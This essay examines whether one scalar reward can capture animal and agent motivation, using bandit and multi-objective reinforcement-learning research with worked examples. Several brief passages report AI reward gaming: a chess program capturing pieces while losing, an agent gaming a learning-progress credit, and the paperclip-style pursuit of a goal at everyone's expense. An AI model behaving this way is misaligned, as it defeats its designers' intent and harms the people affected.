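# Can a Single Reward Number Represent an Agent's Motivation?

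## What are a reward, a bandit and a drive?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error from the consequences of its actions. Many of its ideas came from the psychology of animal learning, and psychologists and neuroscientists now use its mathematics to model animals and people. In almost all of this work, a single number called the reward represents how good or bad an outcome is, and the agent's only task is to collect as much reward as it can.

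Animals need food, water, rest, warmth and safety, and many also need company. How much each of these matters changes over the course of a day. Researchers disagree about whether one number can represent all of this. Some of the disagreement is mathematical, and some arises because people use the same words for different claims.

### The agent and its reward

The usual definitions come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018). It divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in every state, and learning means improving the policy.

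One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. Its state is only the battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. A good policy for a low battery therefore depends on how likely the robot is to run flat while searching.

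A problem of this form, with states, actions, rewards and fixed probabilities that connect them, is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include a record of any past event that affects the future. An animal's state, for example, has to include how dehydrated it is, because the time since its last drink affects what will happen to it next.

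Sutton and Barto also draw the border between agent and environment differently from how a biologist would. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as environment, including an animal's muscles, its sense organs and even the machinery inside its body that computes its reward. An empty stomach is therefore a fact about the environment. This allows the reward to depend on the condition of the body without any change to the framework.

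The agent's aim is the total reward still to come, called the return, and not merely the next payment. Since a task without an end could yield an infinite total, the usual practice is to discount later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives on the third step counts as 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 now, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. Because the outcome of an action depends partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

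States and actions in such problems can be long lists of readings and settings, but Sutton and Barto write that rewards "are always single numbers". Mathematicians call a single number a scalar, hence the term "scalar reward". The designer of the can-collecting robot cares about both collecting cans and not running flat, and had to choose how to weigh them on one scale, where a rescue subtracts as much reward as three cans add.

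### The bandit

Without the changing states, the problem becomes a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler plays several machines, or one machine with several arms, for some number of rounds. Each arm pays out at random around its own average, which the gambler does not know. In the standard version, the averages stay fixed, and pulling an arm does not affect later payouts from any arm.

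The gambler's only difficulty is not knowing which arm pays best. A gambler who keeps to the arm that has paid best so far may never find out that another is better, but learning about the others means giving up money to try them. Theorists often score a strategy by its regret, the total payoff lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. If the best arm pays 1 on average and another pays 0.6, thirty pulls of the worse arm add 12 to the expected regret. This calculation makes sense only because all the payoffs are amounts of the same thing.

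### Two needs and three activities

Now suppose the gambler is an animal with two needs, food and water, and three possible actions. Foraging yields food, drinking yields water, and grazing on wet leaves yields some of each.

| Activity | Food | Water | Worth when hungry (weights 0.75 and 0.25) | Worth when thirsty (weights 0.25 and 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Drink | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
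| Graze on wet leaves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The food and water columns together form a vector reward, which is a list of numbers, one for each kind of benefit or cost. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes this as a multi-objective MDP, which is an ordinary MDP except that each step gives a list of rewards instead of a single reward.

Single numbers can always be ranked, but lists such as (2, 0) and (0, 2) can't be ranked until someone decides how food compares with water. None of the three activities in the table is at least as good as another on both needs and better on one, so all three are Pareto-optimal among them. As *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, vector rewards leave policies without a full ordering, and researchers usually restore one by adding a utility function, or scalarisation, which is a rule that turns the list into a number.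 The most common kind is a weighted sum, which multiplies the food by one weight and the water by another, then adds the results. The two right-hand columns of the table are weighted sums.

### What lasts in a drive

The activities are the same in those two columns. Drinking, for example, yields two units of water in both. The water's worth differs because the animal has changed.

A drive is a lasting disposition to seek one kind of outcome, and its strength at any moment depends on the agent's condition. In the simplest cases, a drive has a setpoint, which is a target level of some internal quantity such as body water, and it grows stronger as the body moves away from that level. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes a family of theories in which motivation consists of several such drives, each with its own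 setpoint. This account fits thirst and body temperature well. The setpoint for company or for knowledge, if there is one, is less obvious.

An animal's motivation can be stable even if it wants water at noon and ignores it an hour later, because the drive for water is different from the value of a drink. The value falls with every mouthful and rises again as the body dries out. The drive is the rule that determines how much a drink is worth at each level of dehydration, and that rule may stay the same for life. An animal that has just drunk its fill still has its thirst drive, just as a thermostat in a warm room still has its setting.

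Value can also change for reasons that have little to do with need. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and afterwards injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third session the injected rats would not eat the pellets. When the lever was returned, now disconnected from the dispenser, these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although none of them had ever been sick after a press. They presumably still got hungry, but pressed less because this particular food had lost its value. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this kind of test, reward devaluation, as a way to distinguish goal-directed action from habit, because an animal acting out of habit would keep pressing.

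If the state includes the animal's thirst, one fixed reward function can assign a high number to a drink when the animal is thirsty and a low number to the same drink when it isn't. So changing values are not, by themselves, evidence against a single reward.

### The reward hypothesis and a bolder claim

Richard Sutton proposed the general claim, called the reward hypothesis, in 2004. Under this hypothesis, every goal or purpose "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the assumptions the field has come to take for granted, though they acknowledge that Sutton offered it as a hypothesis, a way to organise thinking about goals.

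Sutton and three colleagues went further in *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021). They propose that intelligence, including perception, memory, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger down in a real forest, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. None of these abilities needs its own reward, because the squirrel already needs them to stay fed. Their engineering example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It learned to balance attack against defence without a separate reward for doing so.

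Silver and colleagues warn against confusing their hypothesis with Sutton's. Sutton's is about which goals a reward can express, while theirs is about which abilities arise when an agent pursues any one such goal in a rich enough world. Their hypothesis is more ambitious, but it does not imply Sutton's, because intelligence might well grow out of reward maximisation even if some goals could not be written as rewards.

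The squirrel in that example has one need. Silver and colleagues address several needs in one remark, that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they class multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would cover. For the animal in the table, this means choosing the weights and giving it the weighted sum as its reward. Peter Vamplew and collaborators replied, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), that some ways of valuing several objectives cannot be represented by one number.

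### Representation, mechanism and design

Much of the argument since then has run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The claim about representation is that a scalar can describe the agent's preferences. It is true of an agent if someone could write down a reward under which the policies with higher expected return are exactly the ones the agent prefers. The numbers need not exist anywhere except on paper. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. Multiplying every entry in the "hungry" column by ten does not change the animal's ranking of its activities. Sutton's phrase "can be well thought of" suggests this kind of claim, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out the conditions, or axioms, that preferences must meet for it to hold in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

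The claim about mechanism is that the agent computes with one number. AlphaZero was built to do this. Whether an animal does is a question for experiments, because a good description of its behaviour doesn't show how it chooses. Suppose the animal in the table has one circuit for hunger and another for thirst, and the more active circuit shuts the other off. The animal never combines food and water into one value, yet an observer could still invent a score that predicts its choices. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) raises the objection that internal drives often explain biological learning more naturally than a scalar supplied from outside, which counts mostly against the claim about mechanism. Silver and colleagues don't commit to that claim for squirrels, since they call their main hypothesis agnostic about the nature of the agent. They separately conjecture that artificial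 agents which learn by trial and error to maximise reward could reach general intelligence.

That conjecture leads to the claim about design, that it is wise to build agents that maximise one number. Sutton and Barto themselves warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game. Such a program does compute with a single number, but that number does not describe what its makers wanted. Even where a suitable number exists in principle, people may be unable to specify it.

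Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or set up a company. They take this as a sign of how much ability a very simple reward could produce. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note that the example closely resembles a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues paper clips without limit, at everyone else's expense. Both readings could be right, since the first concerns what such an agent could do and the second concerns whether anyone should want it to exist.

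Vamplew and colleagues also recall that Sutton told them, after a talk they gave in 2015, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Whether this is true as a claim about representation depends on the mathematics of preferences. As a claim about how animals choose, it needs evidence from animals. As advice to engineers, it would need a further argument about what happens when the chosen number is slightly wrong.

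## What does a multi-armed bandit leave out of motivation?

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which an agent learns from a scalar reward, and a common laboratory task. *Where does value come from?*, by the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, uses it as the typical example of an experiment on choice, in which a person picks between options that each have an uncertain chance of winning money. The mathematics of the bandit suits money well, but it suits food and water much less well.

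### How a learner finds the best arm

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, write the regret of a learner that has played a bandit with K arms for n rounds as

regret = n × μ* − (μ₁N₁ + μ₂N₂ + … + μ_K N_K)

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, μ₁ is the average payoff of arm 1, and N₁ is the expected number of times the learner pulls arm 1. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, because no learner can ever be certain which arm is best. Auer and colleagues showed that some simple methods achieve this rate.

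The best known of them is the upper confidence bound method, or UCB1. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides, sets out the steps:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. Give each arm a score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / N), where t is the number of the round and N is how often the learner has pulled that arm.
3. Pull the arm with the highest score, update its average, and go back to step 2.

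The bonus measures how little the learner knows about an arm. It shrinks each time the learner pulls that arm and grows slowly, through ln t, while the learner pulls others. The learner can therefore choose an arm either because it has given high rewards or because the learner knows little about it.

Someone has to assign values to food and water before using this method on the animal that forages, drinks and grazes. Suppose a unit of food is worth 0.6 and a unit of water 0.4. The average reward is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for foraging, 0.8 for drinking and 0.9 for grazing on wet leaves. The proof for UCB1 requires rewards between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds 2, halving them all meets this requirement and makes the averages 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45.

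Because the learner always pulls the arm with the highest score, the three scores stay close together. If the learner's averages have settled near the true values, setting the scores equal gives a good estimate of how often it has chosen each activity.

| Rounds so far | Forage | Drink | Graze on wet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 23 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 715 | 120 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 9,205 | 310 | 485 |
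| 100,000 | 98,660 | 500 | 840 |

At first the learner drinks in about one round out of four. Between round 10,000 and round 100,000 it drinks about 190 times, or roughly once every 480 rounds. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of pulls of a worse arm after n rounds is at most 8 ln n divided by the square of its gap from the best arm, plus a small constant. For drinking, that limit is about 2,300 in 100,000 rounds. The learner drinks only to check that foraging is still the better choice, not because it is thirsty. A real animal that drank this rarely would die of thirst, even though its regret would be very low.

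A learner that picked a random arm in one round out of ten would keep drinking regularly. But its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so Auer and colleagues recommend making random choices less often over time.

Changing the reward values doesn't help much either. If water is worth 0.6 and food 0.4, the animal drinks and hardly ever forages. If both are worth the same, the animal has no reason to prefer alternating between foraging and drinking over foraging forever.

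### A reward that works like money

The problem is that the bandit's reward shares four properties with money. Its units are interchangeable, so 1.2 earned from food is as good as 1.2 earned from water. They add up, so the tenth meal counts as much as the first. More is always better, and a payoff is worth the same whatever condition the recipient is in.

Auer and colleagues' main results require each arm's expected payoff to stay the same, whatever has happened before. The results still hold if the payoffs of different arms are linked, or if successive payoffs from one arm are not independent. Eating violates the requirement of a constant expected payoff whenever it makes the next meal less welcome.

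Some researchers have relaxed the rule that more is always better. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a learner with a satisfaction level, a payoff that it treats as good enough. One experiment used eight arms, each with a random chance of paying out. The researchers set the satisfaction level either to a value suited to the problem or to the highest possible payoff, and scored the results by regret. The learner never becomes full, because it compares its satisfaction level with an arm's average payoff, not with how much it has already received.

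Juechems and Summerfield point out that a reinforcement learning agent playing a video game cannot save its reward or spend it later, whereas an animal stores food as fat and a worker saves wages in a bank. The amount stored then affects what the animal or worker should do next.

Even when the reward is money, people do not always maximise it in the way the bandit model assumes. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to work until they have earned a certain amount and then go home, even on days when customers are plentiful and fares are high. A learner that maximised earnings would work longer on those days.

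### Who sets the price?

In the example, someone had to decide that food was worth 0.6 and water 0.4. In a video game, the programmer decides what each event is worth, and the agent receives the points separately from its other inputs. Juechems and Summerfield argue that nothing in nature assigns these values for an animal. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any others, and the animal has to work out what they are worth. Reinforcement learning theory therefore assumes a reward signal that the world does not provide, which they call "the reward paradox."

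A common explanation for where reward comes from is that evolution built animals whose brains automatically turn certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger and fatigue. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, signals these needs to the neurons that respond to reward. They think the explanation works less well for a hamburger offered to a committed vegetarian, or to someone who is nervous before an exam. Sutton and Barto call hunger a fact about the environment, but it seems odd to say the same of a moral conviction.

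This last objection is weaker than it looks, because Sutton and Barto count as part of the agent only what it can change at will, and few people can drop a moral conviction at will. The vegetarian's convictions could therefore go into the state alongside hunger. But putting them there does not settle how much they should lower the value of a hamburger, or who decides that.

Laboratory practice helps hide the problem. Juechems and Summerfield describe how an experimenter keeps a monkey thirsty, rewards it with water and ends the session when it stops working. While the monkey is thirsty, the volume of water measures reward well. The experimenter treats the monkey's fading thirst as a nuisance, but in the wild it would be the reason for the monkey to do something else.

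### Hunger, food and money

In her doctoral thesis, *Physiological Modulation of Learning and Decision-Making*, van Swieten (2020) tested whether hunger changes how much people will pay for everything or only for food. On two mornings about a week apart, once after 14 hours without food and once after a full breakfast, 32 healthy volunteers bid up to £2 on each of 20 foods, 20 other items and 20 gambles with money prizes. At the end of the session, one item and a price were drawn at random. Volunteers who had bid at least that price bought the item at that price, and the others kept their money. Since a bid decided whether they bought the item but not what they paid, it was in their interest to bid exactly what the item was worth to them.

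Volunteers bid more for food when they were hungry (p < 0.0001), but their bids for other items (p = 0.64) and for gambles (p = 0.10) did not change noticeably. The same snack was worth more to the same person on the morning they were hungry, which a fixed value for food cannot represent.

The result for gambles is weaker evidence about how hunger affects the value of money. The volunteers bid in money, so if hunger had made every pound more valuable to them, the prize and the money they bid would have gained value equally, and they would have bid the same amount.

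Other experiments suggest that hunger does affect choices about rewards other than food. In *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, a study from the same project, van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2021) had volunteers choose between two rockets. Each rocket usually flew to its own planet, where a further choice might win them a penny. After a win, hungry volunteers were more inclined to choose the same rocket again, even when that rocket rarely flew to the winning planet and the other usually did. Hunger had no detectable effect on their use of planning. It seems to have increased the influence of a recent reward on the next choice, even though the reward was money.

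Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, measured impatience by how readily people took a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Hunger made people much more impatient for food, and they estimate that about 25% of this effect carried over to other rewards. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reports the same experiment's standardised effects as 1.73 for food and 0.84 for money, but the wider evidence on deprivation and impatience is mixed.

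Hunger raises the value of food far more than the value of other things, but it may also change how people respond to rewards in general. A standard bandit can't represent either effect because it has no state that could include the agent's hunger.

### Arms that wear out and recover

One repair is to let the payoff of an arm fall with use. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, had recommender systems in mind. A listener tires of a song that keeps coming up and enjoys it again after a break. They give each arm a satiation level s, which changes from one round to the next:

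new s = g × (s + u)

The value of u is 1 if the learner has just pulled the arm and 0 otherwise. The share of satiation that carries over is g, a number between 0 and 1. An arm pays b − L × s, where b is its payoff when fresh, s is its satiation, and L is the strength of satiation's effect. The model also includes random noise in the satiation, which the following examples leave out.

One of their plots uses b = 3, g = 0.5 and L = 3. With these values, the first pull gives a reward of 3. Satiation then rises to 0.5, so the second pull gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Satiation rises again to 0.75, and the third pull gives 0.75. An immediate fourth pull would give only about 0.38, but the arm would give 1.69 after one round of rest and 2.34 after two.

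A greedy learner, which always takes the best payoff available, now behaves more like an animal because it moves on when an activity has lost its appeal. Leqi and colleagues proved that greedy behaviour is optimal when all the arms have the same b, g and L, in which case the learner takes the arms in rotation. They connect this with the finding that shoppers switch brands even when price and promotion do not explain the switch.

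When the arms differ, a greedy learner can end up with less total reward. Leqi and colleagues give an example, worked out here for four rounds. Arm A gives a reward of 1 when fresh. Arm B gives 1.875 when fresh, with g = 0.5 and L = 1. The greedy learner pulls B three times, for 1.875, 1.375 and 1.125, since each is more than the 1 it would get from A. In the fourth round either arm gives 1, so its total is 5.375. A more patient learner pulls A instead of B in the third round. It gets 0.125 less in that round, but B recovers and gives 1.5 in the fourth, for a total of 5.75.

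The patient learner has to look ahead, which the learner in a standard bandit never has to do once it knows the payoffs. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, since even three arms and twenty rounds allow about 3.5 billion possible sequences. Leqi and colleagues suggest planning a limited number of rounds at a time. If the learner does not know how quickly the arms wear out, it first has to pull each of them repeatedly to find out.

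Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021), in *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, study a similar problem in live-stream shopping, where a presenter might choose 50 products out of 500 for each day's show and a product sells less well if it appeared the day before. They assume only that an arm's payoff does not fall as the time since its last use grows. Finding the exact best schedule is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method for it in general, and always choosing the arms with the highest immediate payoff can do very badly. They instead use each arm at a fixed interval, such as every second or every fourth day. The more arms the presenter can choose at once, the closer such schedules come to the best possible one. In *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021), the payoff depends on how many rounds in a row the learner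 has spent on an arm or, if the learner has stopped using it, how long ago it stopped.

All these models bring back the state that the standard bandit leaves out. Satiation levels depend on the past and affect future payoffs, so the problem is again a Markov decision process, as Leqi and colleagues acknowledge. This is an odd model of motivation, however, because in the recommender systems the customer gets bored but the company does the learning.

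### One hunger, several foods

In a rebounding bandit, each arm has its own satiation level. Suppose an animal can eat nuts or berries, each with b = 3, g = 0.5 and L = 3. If it eats only nuts, its payoff drops towards zero. If it alternates, it skips each food every other round, and the payoff settles at 2 per round. According to the model, then, an animal with two foods never fills up. Pleasure in a particular taste may work a little like this, but fullness doesn't, because nuts and berries fill the same stomach.

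The remedy is to let one activity affect the payoffs of others that resemble it. *Linear Bandits with Memory* (2023) introduced a model of this kind, and Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, extended it to payoffs such as clicks and ratings. They describe each activity by a list of features, x, and the learner's preferences by another list, θ, with one entry for each feature. Recent activities enter through a table of numbers called the memory matrix:

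A = (I + the sum of xxᵀ over the last m activities)^γ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, and m is the length of the memory. In the simplest version, the expected payoff is x · Aθ. Past activities lower the payoff of similar ones when γ is negative and raise it when γ is positive.

In the running example, an activity's two features can be half the food and half the water it provides, so that foraging is (1, 0), drinking is (0, 1) and grazing is (0.45, 0.45). If θ is (1.2, 0.8) and nothing is in memory, their rewards are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.9, as before. If γ is −1, foraging once halves the value of food from any source. The reward for foraging falls to 0.6 and that for grazing to 0.63, so drinking, still at 0.8, becomes the best choice. Once the animal drinks, the value of water halves too, and foraging is best again. If the animal could also pick berries,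 with features (1, 0), the reward for doing so would have fallen with that for foraging, even if the animal had never picked any.

Planning is still necessary. *Linear Bandits with Memory* proves that a greedy learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, even if it knows θ exactly. Ann and colleagues extend the proof to their wider class of payoffs. Their learner commits to a block of activities, carries it out, and only then revises its estimates and chooses the next block. For the simplest version of the model, they prove that the existing method's regret grows at most roughly with the square root of T, improving on the earlier guarantee of T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound from about 32,000 to 1,000.

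Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, replace the fixed memory with a hidden state that every activity shifts and in which the effects of past activities gradually fade. Over T rounds, their algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of T, compared with T^(2/3) for the earlier method for this model. The learner has to infer the hidden state from its payoffs, as if an animal could tell how hungry it was only from how much it had enjoyed its recent meals, whereas real animals' bodies signal hunger directly.

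None of these models penalizes neglect. The learner collects a reward only from the activity it chooses, so an animal that never drinks misses the pleasure of drinking but suffers no other harm. In a rebounding bandit, the reward from a long-neglected arm recovers to its original level and, apart from noise, rises no further. The model of Simchi-Levi and colleagues resembles thirst more closely because the reward can keep rising with time, but the animal still never becomes dehydrated. Theories that define reward as the reduction of a drive avoid this problem because they start from the condition of the body. Another line of work gives each arm separate rewards for food and water, which shows what the animal lacks but does not specify how it should choose.

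### Paying every activity in learning

The best case for using one measure of reward across many unlike activities comes from research on curiosity. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, Ravichandran (2026) models when to persist and when to give up, using bandits whose arms, like some activities, yield more reward with practice. Curiosity researchers instead treat the improvement itself as the reward. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his collaborators have developed this idea since the 2000s under the name "learning progress". An agent that works this way is autotelic, which means it sets its own goals and pursues them for their own sake.

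A recent example is a system by Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a group that includes Oudeyer. Each arm of their bandit is a goal that the agent could practise. The agent estimates its chance of achieving the goal now and compares this with the estimate that a slightly older version of itself would have given. The credit for the goal is the size of the difference:

credit = |competence now − competence earlier|

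A goal on which the agent has gone from 20% to 50% success earns a credit of 0.3. A goal it has mastered earns nothing, and neither does one it cannot achieve at all. If the agent's success rate on a goal falls from 90% to 70%, that goal earns 0.2, so the agent is more likely to practise it again. The agent chooses goals at random in proportion to their credit, but sometimes tries one regardless of credit.

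Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where the agent can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants that had to be grown first. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. The agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, trained for 500,000 episodes and reached at least 90% success in every category of goal. An agent that chose goals evenly did not reach that level, and neither did one that measured its progress on each goal separately, which never learned to grow carnivores. An agent that was given the researchers' grouping of the goals in advance learned even faster, because it could discard all the impossible ones together.

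This credit avoids several of the faults of the money-like reward. Its value depends on the agent's condition, specifically on what the agent can already do, and declines as the agent masters an activity. It also carries over between arms, because the language model detects similarities between goals, so practice at growing one plant changes the expected progress on others. The agent can even sensibly compare goals with little in common, such as growing a lion and picking up a chair, as things to practise. Gaven and colleagues also cite several experiments in which people free to choose among learning activities seemed to follow their own progress.

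However, the credit only determines what the agent practises next. While practising, the agent learns from a separate reward of 1 for achieving the goal and 0 for failing. Keeping the two apart is probably wise, because an agent that planned ahead to maximise the credit could do so by forgetting a skill and relearning it.

The credit also doesn't measure whether a skill is worth having. Gaven and colleagues judge their agent by its average success over all goals, weighted equally, so the same gain in competence counts as much for a trivial goal as for a vital one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes finding tasks that are both learnable and interesting as a well-known difficulty for autotelic agents. Some researchers have tried to get around it by asking large language models to suggest goals, assuming that the models have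 absorbed human ideas of what is interesting. The paper's experiment tested this assumption by comparing the goals that models and people chose, and the choices differed.

Rewarding learning progress also fails to motivate activities that an agent must repeat long after it has mastered them. An adult animal has little left to learn about drinking, so a drink would earn it almost no reward, just like a goal it could never achieve. Most artificial agents with some form of curiosity therefore have an ordinary reward as well, as Juechems and Summerfield note, and their designers have to decide how much weight to give learning relative to that reward.

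## Does it help if each arm pays several kinds of reward?

Keeping the rewards separate is one way to put off deciding what food, water or learning is worth. Each pull of an arm then returns a vector reward, such as 2 units of food and 0 of water for foraging, and the learner keeps an average for each kind of reward.

### Regret without a common unit

*Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms* (Drugan and Nowe, 2013) sets out the standard version of this problem, the multi-objective bandit. Each arm's average rewards are fixed, as in the standard bandit. An arm is dominated, and so not Pareto-optimal, if another arm does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

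Ordinary regret needs a single best arm to compare with, but here several arms may be best in different ways. Drugan and Nowe therefore measure how much better an arm would have to become on every objective at once before it stopped being dominated:

Pareto gap of arm a = the largest ε ≥ 0 for which some arm pays at least ε more than a on every objective

Suppose the animal can also graze on dry grass, which yields 0.5 of food and 0.3 of water. Wet leaves yield 0.9 of each, which is 0.4 more food and 0.6 more water. The Pareto gap of dry grass is the smaller of these differences, 0.4. Pareto regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms chosen in each round, so a hundred rounds on dry grass add 40 to it.

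Their learning method, Pareto UCB1, adds an exploration bonus to each of an arm's average rewards. It then finds the arms whose lists of adjusted averages are not dominated by any other arm's list, and picks one of those arms at random. Its Pareto regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in UCB1. The proven limit on this regret includes a term for every dominated arm, and that term becomes very large if the arm's gap is small. The limit also rises slightly with the number of objectives.

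### Finding one winner is enough

It seems natural that learning about more objectives should be harder. Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, proved that, measured by Pareto regret, it isn't. Their algorithm looks for an arm that is clearly the best on any one objective:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound for each arm on each objective. For every objective, find the two arms with the highest upper bounds.
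3. If the leader's lower bound on some objective is above the runner-up's upper bound, pull that leader in every remaining round.
4. Otherwise, take the objective whose leading pair is the most uncertain, pull the less certain of the two arms, and go back to step 2.

If an arm is the single best on one objective, no other arm can dominate it, because a dominating arm must be at least as good on every objective. Its Pareto gap is therefore zero, so Pareto regret stops growing once the algorithm plays only that arm.

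How long this takes depends on the objective with the clearest winner. Let g be the largest lead that any arm has over the second-best arm on a single objective. With K arms and T rounds, Guan and Xu's limit on expected Pareto regret is about

64 × K × ln T / g

plus small terms. If the winner leads by 0.001 on one objective and by 1 on another, the learner can ignore the difficult objective. The number of objectives does not appear in the main term at all. No method can improve on this rate in general, because some multi-objective bandits simply pay the same reward several times over, and these are ordinary bandits in disguise. The result does require at least one objective with a single winner.

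Guan and Xu tested the algorithm on data from Spotify and from KuaiRec, a record of how people watched short videos. For Spotify, the arms were music genres, and each pull drew a track scored on six qualities such as popularity, energy and danceability. For KuaiRec, the arms were videos, and the 26 objectives measured how much of each video different groups of users watched. Each test had ten arms and a million rounds. The algorithm had the lowest Pareto regret in all six groups of tests. In one Spotify group its average regret was 3, compared with 338 for the best rival and 2,585 for Pareto UCB1. The advantage was much smaller in two of the three KuaiRec groups, where the best rival's regret was 1.7 and 1.2 times the algorithm's.

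These margins probably overstate the algorithm's advantage somewhat. Guan and Xu tuned its confidence bounds on separate data, which made them at most a tenth as wide as those in the proof, but ran the competing algorithms with the settings recommended in their original papers.

They also measured fairness. For each arm chosen, they took its score on its worst objective, subtracted this from the highest such score of any arm, and added up the differences. Their algorithm was the fairest in three of the six groups. In one of the others, a Spotify group, its total shortfall was about 223,000, against 125,000 for a method that ran UCB1 on a set of weighted sums.

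### No regret and no water

Foraging, drinking and grazing on wet leaves are all Pareto-optimal, so an animal that only forages has zero Pareto regret even though it dies of thirst.

Guan and Xu's algorithm would lead the animal to this kind of end. After rewards are halved to fit their scale of 0 to 1, foraging yields 1 unit of food and grazing, the runner-up, yields 0.45, a lead of 0.55. Drinking has the same lead on water. With a million rounds, the bounds used in the proof would separate after roughly 370 pulls of each activity. The animal would then spend almost 999,000 rounds only foraging or only drinking, depending on which winner it happened to identify first.

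Pareto UCB1 would keep the animal alive, even though its regret is usually higher. Once it knew the averages well, it would choose each of the three activities about equally often, averaging 0.97 of food and 0.97 of water per round. Drugan and Nowe wanted this even spread, and proposed measuring "unfairness" separately, as the variance in how often the learner pulls each Pareto-optimal arm. But choosing activities equally often doesn't guarantee that the animal's needs are met equally. Davoodi and Maghsudi (2025), in *Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, object that Pareto-optimal arms may cluster near one extreme. If the animal knew nine ways of foraging, each with slightly more food and slightly less water than the next, and only one way of drinking, it would drink in one round out of ten if it chose them all equally often.

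Pareto regret can be zero even for a plainly bad arm. Davoodi and Maghsudi consider three arms with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The third is useless, but its Pareto gap is zero because neither of the others gives more reward on both objectives. Likewise, if wet leaves were unavailable, an animal that slept all day and got nothing would have no Pareto regret.

Adding an objective can make matters worse by making every policy count as equally good. In *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits* (Guan and Xu, 2026), the rewards have no fixed averages, and Pareto regret compares the learner's total on each objective with the totals of each single arm. The best achievable regret rate is again independent of the number of objectives, and a learner can reach it by attending to any one of them. Guan and Xu note that if some objective gives the same reward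 whatever the learner does, Pareto regret is zero for every policy. The same is true of Drugan and Nowe's version. If the animal's rewards included air, which every activity supplies equally, no activity could be better than another on every reward, and nothing the animal did would count as a mistake.

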